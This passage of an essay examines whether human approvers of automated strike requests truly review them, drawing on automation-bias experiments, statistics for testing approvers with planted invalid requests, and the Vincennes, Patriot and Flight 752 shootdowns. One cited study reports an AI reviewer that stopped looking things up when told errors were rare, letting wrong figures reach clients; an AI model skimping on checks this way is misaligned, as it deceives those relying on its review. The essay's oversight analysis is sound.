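Other models of people working through queues leave this value out. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) models an operator whose speed depends on their current state. It proposes a rule for when to give the operator the next task, and proves that the rule keeps the queue stable at the highest request rate any rule could handle. A queue is stable if its backlog doesn't grow without limit, so it can be stable even when the approver says yes to every request after five seconds.

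*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* comes closer to the approver's problem. Software recommends whether the operator should handle a task with high or low fidelity. High fidelity takes longer because the operator examines more detail, and every waiting task adds a penalty for each unit of delay. In a targeting cell, a low-fidelity recommendation would tell the operator to review a strike less carefully because others are waiting. Somebody would have to decide beforehand how much care the operator could give up to reduce delay.

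### Why people miss what they rarely see

If the software works well, few of the requests that reach an approver should be invalid, and people are bad at finding rare things. The evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which participants look for a particular item, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. The invalid request corresponds to the rare item in these experiments.

In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7 percent of the items they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more when the item appears in 10 percent of images or fewer, and cites miss rates of up to 30 percent for radiologists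 and 95 percent for baggage screeners. The figures for radiologists and screeners come from real workplaces, where rarity is only one of several causes of misses.

When the item is rare, people could become worse at seeing it, or they could demand more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory can separate these two effects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared results when the item appeared in 1 to 30 percent of images with results when it appeared in 40 to 60 percent. Rarity raised the criterion, the amount of evidence people demanded, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Sensitivity, their ability to see the item, differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

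Small studies tended to find larger shifts in the criterion, so weak results may have gone unpublished and the true effect may be smaller. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their requirements, because publications didn't report enough data for the rest. But Horowitz's earlier review of 13 publications also found that rarity affects the criterion rather than sensitivity.

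The formula gives a higher criterion when invalid requests are rare, so these misses are not necessarily due to carelessness. If Wolfe's participants made false alarms as often as misses when half the images contained the item, their d′ was about 3. At a prevalence of 1 percent, someone with that sensitivity who wanted to make as few errors as possible would miss 53 percent of the items. The participants missed 30 percent, so under this assumption they were more suspicious than someone who considered misses and false alarms equally bad should be.

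When better software makes invalid requests rarer, the approver catches a smaller share of them. With a d′ of 2, equal weight on both kinds of error and 30 requests an hour, reducing the share of invalid requests from 10 to 2 percent cuts invalid approvals from 1.6 an hour to 0.5, so fewer people die by mistake. But the share of invalid requests that the approver catches falls from 46 to 17 percent, so the approver contributes less to safety just when commanders have the most reason to feel reassured.

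People may also stop looking sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which searchers have a second threshold for how long to look before deciding that nothing is there. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018) reaches a similar result by calculating how a perfectly rational person would allocate attention when it takes effort. A "skeptic", who starts out uncertain, decides slowly but accurately, while a "believer", who is already fairly confident, gives up some accuracy for speed. An approver who has seen fifty valid requests in a row has good reason to be a believer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that habit also plays a part in simple experiments, where people can fall into a rhythm of giving the same response and answer "absent" before they have finished looking.

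Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how much rarity shifted the criterion. They also found that time limits had no reliable effect on that shift, but this is weak evidence that hurrying is harmless. That analysis didn't test whether time limits lowered sensitivity, and they note that experiments with short limits often used easier images.

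Rarity shifted participants' criterion considerably further when they learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In some categorization tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and as one category becomes rarer, people start to include doubtful cases that they would previously have left out.

It's unclear which pattern approvers would follow. They may see within minutes whether a weapon hit its target, but they rarely learn whether the person struck was a combatant, and they usually get no feedback on requests they refuse. If they treat every hit as confirmation that the request was valid, they could become steadily less suspicious, like participants who heard "correct" after nearly every image.

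Researchers disagree about whether forcing people to slow down helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Detection increased only when they inserted short bursts in which the item was common and participants received feedback, and this also produced more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite a different study in which forced delays did reduce the shift in the criterion. A delay presumably helps people who answer out of habit more than people who have looked carefully and found the evidence weak, so a mandatory five-second pause before a strike would at best address habitual answers.

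A newer remedy, mixing in test images known to contain the item, appears to work without making people more suspicious. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) told participants after each test image whether they had found the item, and participants missed fewer rare items. Eye tracking showed that they inspected no more objects than before and kept the same criterion, but looked more readily at objects that resembled the items in the test images. The benefit was greatest for the kind of item most common in the test images. By analogy, approvers who practise on requests that mistake tractors for launchers may get better at catching that mistake but not at recognizing an aid worker's car.

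### Experiments with combat identification aids

The calculations so far assume that the approver judges only the evidence. A real request also includes the software's assessment that the target is valid, which can change what the approver is able to see and how readily they refuse.

Some aids only organize information about a target, while others recommend a decision. A wrong recommendation is probably harder to overcome than badly organized information, because the approver has to notice the mistake and then overrule a stated conclusion. An aid that is usually right may be especially dangerous when it fails, since the approver has had little reason to look for errors.

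A wrong recommendation might lower sensitivity by drawing the approver's attention away from the relevant evidence, or raise the criterion by making the approver demand more evidence before disagreeing. Researchers can't distinguish these effects from overall accuracy and speed alone.

In a recent test, USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, gave 17 serving military aviators four simultaneous tasks with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. The more they relied on the automation, the better they performed. Relying on a good aid can therefore be sensible, but none of the tasks involved approving a strike, so the result is little evidence of how well people catch invalid requests.

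Knowing how reliable an aid is should help people set their criterion. Suppose soldiers carry a device that recognizes friendly troops by their transponders and answers "unknown" when it gets no signal. An "unknown" could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment, so knowing how often it turns out to be a friend would give soldiers a better basis for deciding how readily to shoot. Bryant reports that people's trust in combat identification aids guides how they use them, even though that trust isn't necessarily well calibrated.

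An accurate confidence score on the approver's display could have the same benefit, because it shows the approver how much to trust the software's answer. But a better-placed criterion for firing doesn't make friends and enemies easier to tell apart. Soldiers who know that an "unknown" is often a friend can hold their fire more often, but they will then also spare more enemies.

Changing the display may also improve sensitivity. Bryant reports that in the last of three Canadian experiments on these aids, participants' sensitivity increased when researchers showed the aid's reliability as a graphic that visibly degraded. Combining this information with the rest of the display, instead of showing it separately, also led people to rely on the aid more appropriately. In other experiments in the project, researchers found that uncertain visual and behavioural cues affected identification accuracy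 and could increase the risk of friendly fire.

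## Testing whether approvals are considered

An approval log can't show whether the approver would have refused an invalid request, which is what an inspector or commander needs to know. Asking the approvers is unlikely to reveal this. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral decisions in the military, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and some wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. But in experiments that recorded people's choices, participants often deferred to a machine, even when its advice was random.

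### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies, instead of looking at the evidence. People with this habit may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A closely related problem is complacency, which means checking a machine too rarely, usually because other work needs attention at the same time.

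Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both problems in 2010 and traced them to how people divide their attention. Complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks at once, much like an approver handling a queue of requests, a chat window and a radio. Experts were affected as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably fixed the problems.

People can make more of these errors when the software is better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more of them with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organization may instruct staff, through its standing procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and retraining individual approvers would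 not fix that.

### Experiments with simulated strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers a twelve-round drone-warfare game. Each round showed eight images of possible destinations for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteer said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible and disagreed with the volunteer in half the rounds, regardless of the right answer.

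When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their decision about firing went against their first identification 62 percent of the time. Their first identifications were right 72 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 percent after a disagreement. In an online version with 423 people, both reversal rates were about 67 percent, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed 65 percent of their identifications even when the machine's disagreement appeared in a text box.

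These rates cover all first answers, including wrong ones, and people were less likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. Deferring could also be reasonable. If two judges make unrelated mistakes, someone who is right 72 percent of the time does better to switch whenever the other is right more often than that. Participants in the online version rated the robot as more capable than themselves, though they had no good evidence for this and nobody told them after a round who had been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the game does not resemble military targeting, but military approvers also seldom learn whether they or the software were right.

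Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to combat identification. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then got advice that was randomly right or wrong, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, a figure that includes rounds where the advice matched their first answer.

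People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. However, participants identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin, so they lost little by taking advice.

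Soldiers may be better than the public at resisting wrong AI advice. Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group. The cadets had also scored much higher during practice, with 77 percent right compared with 52 percent, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

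Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Approvers who adjust their trust this way depend on whoever writes the description to be accurate.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would suggest too little trust. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials they analysed almost equals the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change. If so, the 8 and 18 percent figures are also too low, for a similar reason.

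Time pressure may lead people to rely more on software, though the evidence for this is thinner. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, had 16 people, mostly students, match missiles to missions by hand or with the help of software that produced an acceptable but usually not optimal plan. In one of the two five-minute sessions, new orders reversed the priorities with ninety seconds left to replan. The odds of using the software were twice as high in that session (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4 times). Neither the scores nor the participants' sequences of actions changed significantly.

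The participant who did best under pressure trusted the algorithm and then improved its plan by reassigning a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Frequent use of automation is therefore not rubber-stamping in itself, and an inspector has to find out what approvers do with the software's output.

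### How long each request stayed open

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, and a very short review can rule out a considered approval. Some reviews in Gaza reportedly took 20 seconds, which would not be enough time to watch two minutes of video. An inspector can work out the minimum time the necessary checks take and count the approvals made in less.

An average review time can hide very quick approvals. If an approver answers ninety requests in five seconds each and spends twenty minutes on each of ten others, the average is just over two minutes. Only the full distribution of review times shows the ninety quick answers. Comparing review time with the difficulty of the request and the length of the queue also helps. If an approver spends eight seconds on both a house in a town and a rocket launcher in the desert, they are probably not adjusting the review to the target.

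Long review times prove much less, because a request can stay open while the approver answers the radio, and approvers who know that someone is timing them can wait before approving. A mandatory five-second pause would probably produce many approvals at six seconds. Short times can also mislead, because an experienced approver may need only a moment to recognize a familiar launcher. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI systems that build and test software, compares the median review time with the time available and the length of the queue. This comparison can show that reviewers had enough time, but not how they used it.

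### Refusals, and how many were due

A station that has approved 300 requests without a refusal may be rubber-stamping them, or all 300 may have been valid. If 10 percent of requests are invalid, a careful operator would be expected to refuse about 30, and the chance that all 300 were valid is practically zero. If 1 percent are invalid, the expected number of refusals is three, and the chance is 5 percent. If only one request in a thousand is invalid, the chance is 74 percent, so the absence of refusals is weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

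*Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes the stricter view that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. This is too strong when the record is short, and it can be unfair to an honest approver with weak evidence. The earlier approver with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, who weighted both kinds of error equally, would refuse only about two of 300 requests on average and would have a one-in-ten chance of refusing none.

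Thorough checking sometimes finds nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. The drafts apparently had no errors, since the AI that wrote them made none of its own in 140 documents.

Estimating the share of invalid requests takes a lot of work, because someone has to re-examine a random sample with more time and better evidence than the approver had. At ninety minutes per request, a sample of 100 takes 150 hours. If ten of them turn out to be invalid, the true share could still be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent, which means the approver should have refused somewhere between 15 and 53 of the 300 requests.

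An approver can refuse the right number of requests without refusing the right ones. Suppose 30 of 300 requests are invalid. An approver who refuses every tenth request without reading it will refuse 30, but on average only three of those will be invalid, and the other 27 invalid requests will go ahead.

### Evidence the approver opened

Software can record whether the approver replayed the video, looked at earlier images or opened the map of protected sites. An approver who did none of these things cannot have checked that material, unless the first screen already showed everything they needed.

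*Counting the Bandages* illustrates what such a record can reveal. Its AI reviewer checked documents from another AI with an error rate of 30 percent. When the researchers told the reviewer the true rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they told it 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases instead of none. The reviewer looked things up less often, but when it did, it was no more willing to accept doubtful figures. Its instructions described the burden of checking, so the result is poor evidence about people. Still, a count of lookups would have exposed the problem before any client complained.

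Approvers can easily satisfy a rule that demands five clicks without reading what appears on the screen. Click records can also miss a change in behaviour. Boussemart and colleagues logged every mouse action and found three recurring patterns that covered about 85 percent of the actions. These patterns didn't change significantly under time pressure, although the odds of calling on the automation doubled.

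A better version of this test includes evidence that should make approvers refuse. In a practice request, the video might show a child in the compound two minutes before launch, as it did in Kabul. If approvers open the video and still approve the request, they did not check it.

### Agreement with a second reviewer

An inspector can have another qualified person review the same requests, then compare the two sets of answers. Raw agreement is nearly useless when almost every answer is yes, because two people who each refuse 15 of 300 requests at random will agree on about 90 percent of them.

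Suppose the two reviewers actually agree on 94 percent of requests. That is only 37 percent of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement, a fraction statisticians call Cohen's kappa. Both reviewers refused the same six requests, and each approved nine that the other refused. The inspector should look at all eighteen disagreements, because one reviewer was wrong in each.

Comparing two reviewers' answers can't reveal mistakes that both make, which may be why the additional reviewers in Kabul missed the error. A second reviewer therefore needs the raw evidence and more time, and should not see the first reviewer's answer.

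*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This is hard to arrange for an approver, because a request reaches them only after the software has classified the object as a target. A tester could solve this by also sending requests for objects that the software had rejected, so that receiving a request would no longer reveal the software's classification.

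### Planted invalid requests

A tester can also send approvers requests that the tester knows are invalid. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest this for banks whose staff approve the actions of AI agents. The bank would occasionally insert a wrong action, see whether the reviewer catches it, and intercept it before it takes effect.

Hsu and colleagues also propose that if the logs show people approving by reflex, the system should no longer count as one in which a person approves every important action, whatever its settings require. By the same reasoning, a weapon whose approvers act by reflex would count as one that selects its own targets. In the United States, it would then normally need senior review.

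If a hidden tag is all that prevents a planted test request from leading to a strike, a software fault could kill someone. Replaying recorded missions on a console with no connection to a weapon is safer, but approvers may then realize that they are in an exercise.

If an approver misses 5 percent of invalid requests, the chance of catching n planted ones in a row is 0.95 to the power n. That is 5.1 percent for 58 requests and 4.8 percent for 59, so an approver has to catch all 59 before an inspector can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 5 percent. *Counting the Bandages* uses the shortcut of dividing three by the error rate, which gives 60. The table shows how many planted requests the inspector needs to support other claims, and how many more are needed if the approver misses one or two.

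| Miss rate the inspector wants to rule out | Requests needed, no misses | Requests needed, one miss | Requests needed, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Before starting, the inspector has to decide how many invalid requests to use and how many misses to allow. An inspector who adds more requests after every miss until the total looks good enough will pass too many bad stations. A strict test will also fail some good approvers, because someone who misses only 2 percent of invalid requests has a 30 percent chance of catching all 59.

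If a test contains only invalid requests, an approver who refuses everything gets a perfect score. The tester must therefore include valid requests too, and report to the commander both the miss rate (the share of invalid requests approved) and the share of valid requests refused. An approver with a d′ of 2 can bring the miss rate down to 5 percent only by refusing 36 percent of valid requests.

The planted cases must also differ from one another. Fifty-nine pictures of tractors mainly test whether an approver can recognize tractors. *Counting the Bandages* reports a similar limitation with its 140 error-free documents. If they were independent, they would put the error rate below 2.1 percent, but they came from only 20 sets of material.

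According to the same study, planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. Testers can make the planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes from investigated strikes, but this leaves out mistakes nobody has discovered, which may be the hardest to catch.

### Testing under wartime conditions

Approvers catch fewer invalid requests when they have less time to review each one, so a test with few requests would overstate how well they would perform in wartime. The tester should send requests at the highest rate the force expects in war, bunched as they would be in a real attack, along with the usual chat messages and radio calls.

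The test should also cover whole shifts, because approvers get tired as a shift goes on and a long run of valid requests can make approval a habit. To claim a miss rate under 5 percent for the last two hours of a shift, the inspector needs to plant 59 cases in those two hours.

Approvers must not know which cases the tester has planted. An outdated map, an unusual file number or a supervisor who comes over to watch could give a case away, so the supervisor shouldn't know either. Approvers will probably know that tests take place, so on a live station, someone with doubts about a real request might approve it on the assumption that it is only a test.

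Planted cases should be about as rare as real invalid requests, because approvers catch a larger share of invalid requests when such requests are common. If the tester plants one case in every fifty requests, planting 59 cases takes 2,950 requests. An approver who handles ten requests an hour would need about 37 eight-hour shifts to get through them, or about six shifts at sixty an hour.

A force can finish sooner by spreading the cases over ten approvers, but then each gets only about six. An approver who misses one invalid request in five still has a 26 percent chance of catching all six, so the result would measure the group's average but give little information about any one person.

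### A working definition of rubber-stamping

An inspector can measure rubber-stamping by subtracting the approval rate for invalid requests from the approval rate for valid ones. Approval is rubber-stamping when the difference is close to zero, meaning that an invalid request is about as likely to be approved as a valid one.

For the earlier approver with a d′ of 1, the difference is about 4 percentage points. If 10 percent of incoming requests are invalid, 9.6 percent of the requests this person approves will be invalid, so the review hardly changes the risk of a mistaken strike. For the approver with a d′ of 2, the difference is 44 points, and only 5.8 percent of approved requests are invalid.

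An approver is rubber-stamping if their approval rates for valid and invalid requests differ by less than some threshold. Ten percentage points is a reasonable threshold, although any choice is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose that a tester sends 60 valid and 60 invalid requests, and the approver approves all the valid ones and 59 of the invalid ones. The measured difference is less than 2 points and, allowing for chance, the true difference is probably no more than 9, so this approver is rubber-stamping.

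Suppose instead that the approver approves 57 of the valid requests and 51 of the invalid ones. The measured difference in approval rates is 10 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from about −1 to 22. Four times as many requests, with the same approval rates, would narrow this range to between 5 and 16 points, which still wouldn't settle the matter. The inspector should then report that the test was inconclusive.

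A difference above ten points does not make approvals considered. An approver who approves every valid request and refuses 15 percent of invalid ones has a difference of 15 points but still approves 85 percent of the invalid requests. An approver who refuses everything has a difference of zero, so the definition makes sense only for stations that approve strikes.

Fast experts do well under this definition if they still judge requests accurately. An approver might take four seconds per request, yet refuse nine in ten invalid requests and seldom refuse a valid one. A test based on review time would flag this person, even though their answers clearly depend on the requests.

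An approver can catch many of the planted invalid requests and still approve one kind almost automatically. For example, an approver might catch 19 of 20 tractors that the software mistook for launchers, but only one of 20 civilian cars that it mistook for an enemy commander's. That is half of all the planted cases. The inspector should therefore apply the definition separately to each kind of invalid request. These must include strikes on a real military target with too many civilians nearby, because an expert at recognizing launchers may not notice that problem in four seconds.

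An honest approver who has no information that separates valid from invalid requests is also rubber-stamping under this definition, even if they spend twenty minutes on each one. Their effort makes the people near the target no safer, though the label sounds unfair because it usually implies carelessness. The definition should be used to judge the approval station, and whether the individual is to blame is a separate question.

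The tester can look for the reason an approver misses invalid requests by changing one thing at a time. If the approver catches more of them when requests arrive more slowly, there was too little time. If an extra camera image helps, there was too little evidence. If neither helps but a colleague does better with the same material, the approver may need training. Some approvers may recognize invalid requests and approve them anyway. The inspector should then find out what happens to people at that station who refuse.

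## Air defence, where the decision lasts seconds

An air defence crew often has less than the four minutes that the earlier time budget allowed for the easiest dynamic request. Crews have worked under this pressure for more than forty years, and some of their mistakes led to detailed investigations, so there is a record of what people do when the engagement window is too short for a proper review.

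### How Patriot and Aegis share the work

Patriot is a ground-based US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis does a similar job on US Navy ships. Both use radar to follow each object in the air as a "track", a running record of its position, height and speed. Software or people label the track friendly, unknown or hostile. One clue is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code.

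*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares what Patriot and Aegis can do by themselves. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, software identifies and ranks threats, but the crew must consent before the system fires. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless the crew intervenes. Aegis offers the same choice, and its crews can also automate individual tasks, such as sending IFF queries to every aircraft in a certain area.

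*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as closer to all or nothing. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. An engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly.

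The time to decide is short because the targets are fast. It is roughly the distance between where radar detects an object and the point by which the defender must fire, divided by the object's speed. If radar detects an aircraft 47 nautical miles away and the ship must fire before it comes within ten, an aircraft flying six nautical miles a minute leaves about six minutes.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation (Bertuccelli, 2004), gives flight times of three to seven minutes for two types of Iraqi ballistic missile. Detection takes 20 seconds, the officer's checks take 10 to 60, and preparing the interceptor takes another 20. The checks therefore take up between a fifth and three fifths of the total, and automatic mode can remove them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode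 for several of the guns and missiles that protect a ship or base at close range.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser shot it down, killing about 290 people. The timeline comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

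| Time (UTC) | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Radar detects the aircraft at 900 feet |
| 06:49 | More than 40 | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 40 | Crew members hear a report of an F-14 fighter, and one of the ship's guns fails |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire, and the aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet |
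| 06:53 | 15–16 | The aircraft gets a last warning, and soon afterwards a sailor reports that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 9–10 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | Two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

Just over seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of the aircraft for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, put the time for the final decision at less than a minute.

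The ship's equipment had recorded the climb correctly, and individual consoles showed it. But the large screens in front of Rogers couldn't show altitude in real time, and his was set to follow the gunboats. He relied on an officer beside him, who relied on a petty officer's increasingly agitated reports that the aircraft was diving and speeding up. Crist wrote that a quick look at the officer's console would have shown the opposite. Medical experts suggested that the petty officer was so sure he was watching a fighter that his mind rejected contrary evidence.

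Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to the investigation, Aegis could not recognize aircraft types, so people had to make that judgement. It did detect a code of the type the airliner was sending. An operator labelled the aircraft an F-14 after receiving a military code once. That code may have come from another aircraft, because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport.

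The rules also encouraged the crew to fire. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Local directives labelled every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The airliner did not answer any of the radio warnings, but Bode and Watts note that its pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

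Reviewers disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought correct information would probably not have settled whether the aircraft was a threat, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Rogers could not safely gain time by waiting, since the aircraft came five or six miles closer every minute and Iran had missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. But the crew did have the few seconds needed to check the altitude.

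A nearby frigate, USS Sides, received the same radar data. According to Bode and Watts, its captain concluded that the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft, which shows that the evidence for the right answer was available in time. But he wasn't fighting gunboats and the aircraft wasn't flying towards him, so Rogers might not have been able to reach the same conclusion.

The mistaken picture persisted after the battle. Crowe first told the public that the airliner had been diving outside its usual corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. Investigators found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

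### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The US Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very confident in Patriot's automatic mode, which crews had used against Iraqi Scud missiles. Bode and Watts note that a report for Congress later found that Patriot had brought down fewer than 9 percent of the Scuds. But the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default.

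On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that when the jet began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

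The crew apparently had to order this launch. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Requiring consent did not prevent the error, because nearly everything the crew could see supported the misidentification. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor view of the wider airspace.

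The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited to fire. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to engage early, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

According to Hawley, commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting its launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made one ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because Patriot was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

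Bertuccelli's 10 to 60 seconds is the best available guide to how long the officer had. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley attributes to hindsight. A longer look might have exposed the false track, but the officer did not realize that his order would fire a missile, so he had little reason to spend more time checking the track.

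Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Patriot fired no more missiles and hit no more friendly aircraft. No further ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

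### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Flight 752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit used a Tor-M1, a Russian vehicle-mounted short-range missile system. According to Bode and Watts, its operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

Such vehicles usually aren't connected to the national radar network, so the operator probably couldn't see which flights controllers were expecting. Headquarters had put air defences on their highest alert and warned several times that cruise missiles were coming. The operator tried to ask for permission to fire, but either jamming or heavy network traffic stopped the message from getting through.

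The airliner's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor should have suggested that it was not a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that a person made the mistake, since Tor's software was unlikely to confuse two objects that fly so differently. With more time, the operator might have noticed the difference or reached a superior. But he apparently needed permission and fired without it. He took the lack of an answer as approval, or at least decided that he couldn't wait for one.

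This account is less reliable than the other two. It relies mainly on press reports from the days after the shootdown, including statements by commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that fired. Those commanders had an interest in stressing how little time the operator had.

### Army and Navy crews

After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting research, doubts that they can. People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right. When something unusual happens, they first have to work out what is going on, which takes up part of the minute they have to decide.

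Hawley also found that training had emphasized rote drills over judgement and had taught crews to trust the system without question. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if someone has to press a button. The Tornado case fits this description. He had given many of the same warnings in an unpublished 1992 paper, so they were not just hindsight. His findings agree with the experiments on automation bias described earlier.

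The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still left these jobs before becoming truly proficient, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script.

The Navy took a different approach with similar technology. According to Kahn and colleagues, it has several sailors identify each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warns them that IFF equipment can fail. Yet scepticism towards machines did not prevent the error on the Vincennes, because the officers trusted one another's reports over the data on their own consoles. Rogers, the captain, had also moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him and put someone inexperienced in that officer's usual post. Crist concluded that this removed a check on the information reaching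 Rogers.

Three accidents are too few to show which service's approach is safer. But they suggest, as the Kabul strike did, that extra time helps only if the crew uses it to look at independent evidence. Some ways to help crews do this take no extra time. After the Vincennes investigation, for example, Crowe recommended considering a sign on the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

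### Has the accepted standard of control fallen?

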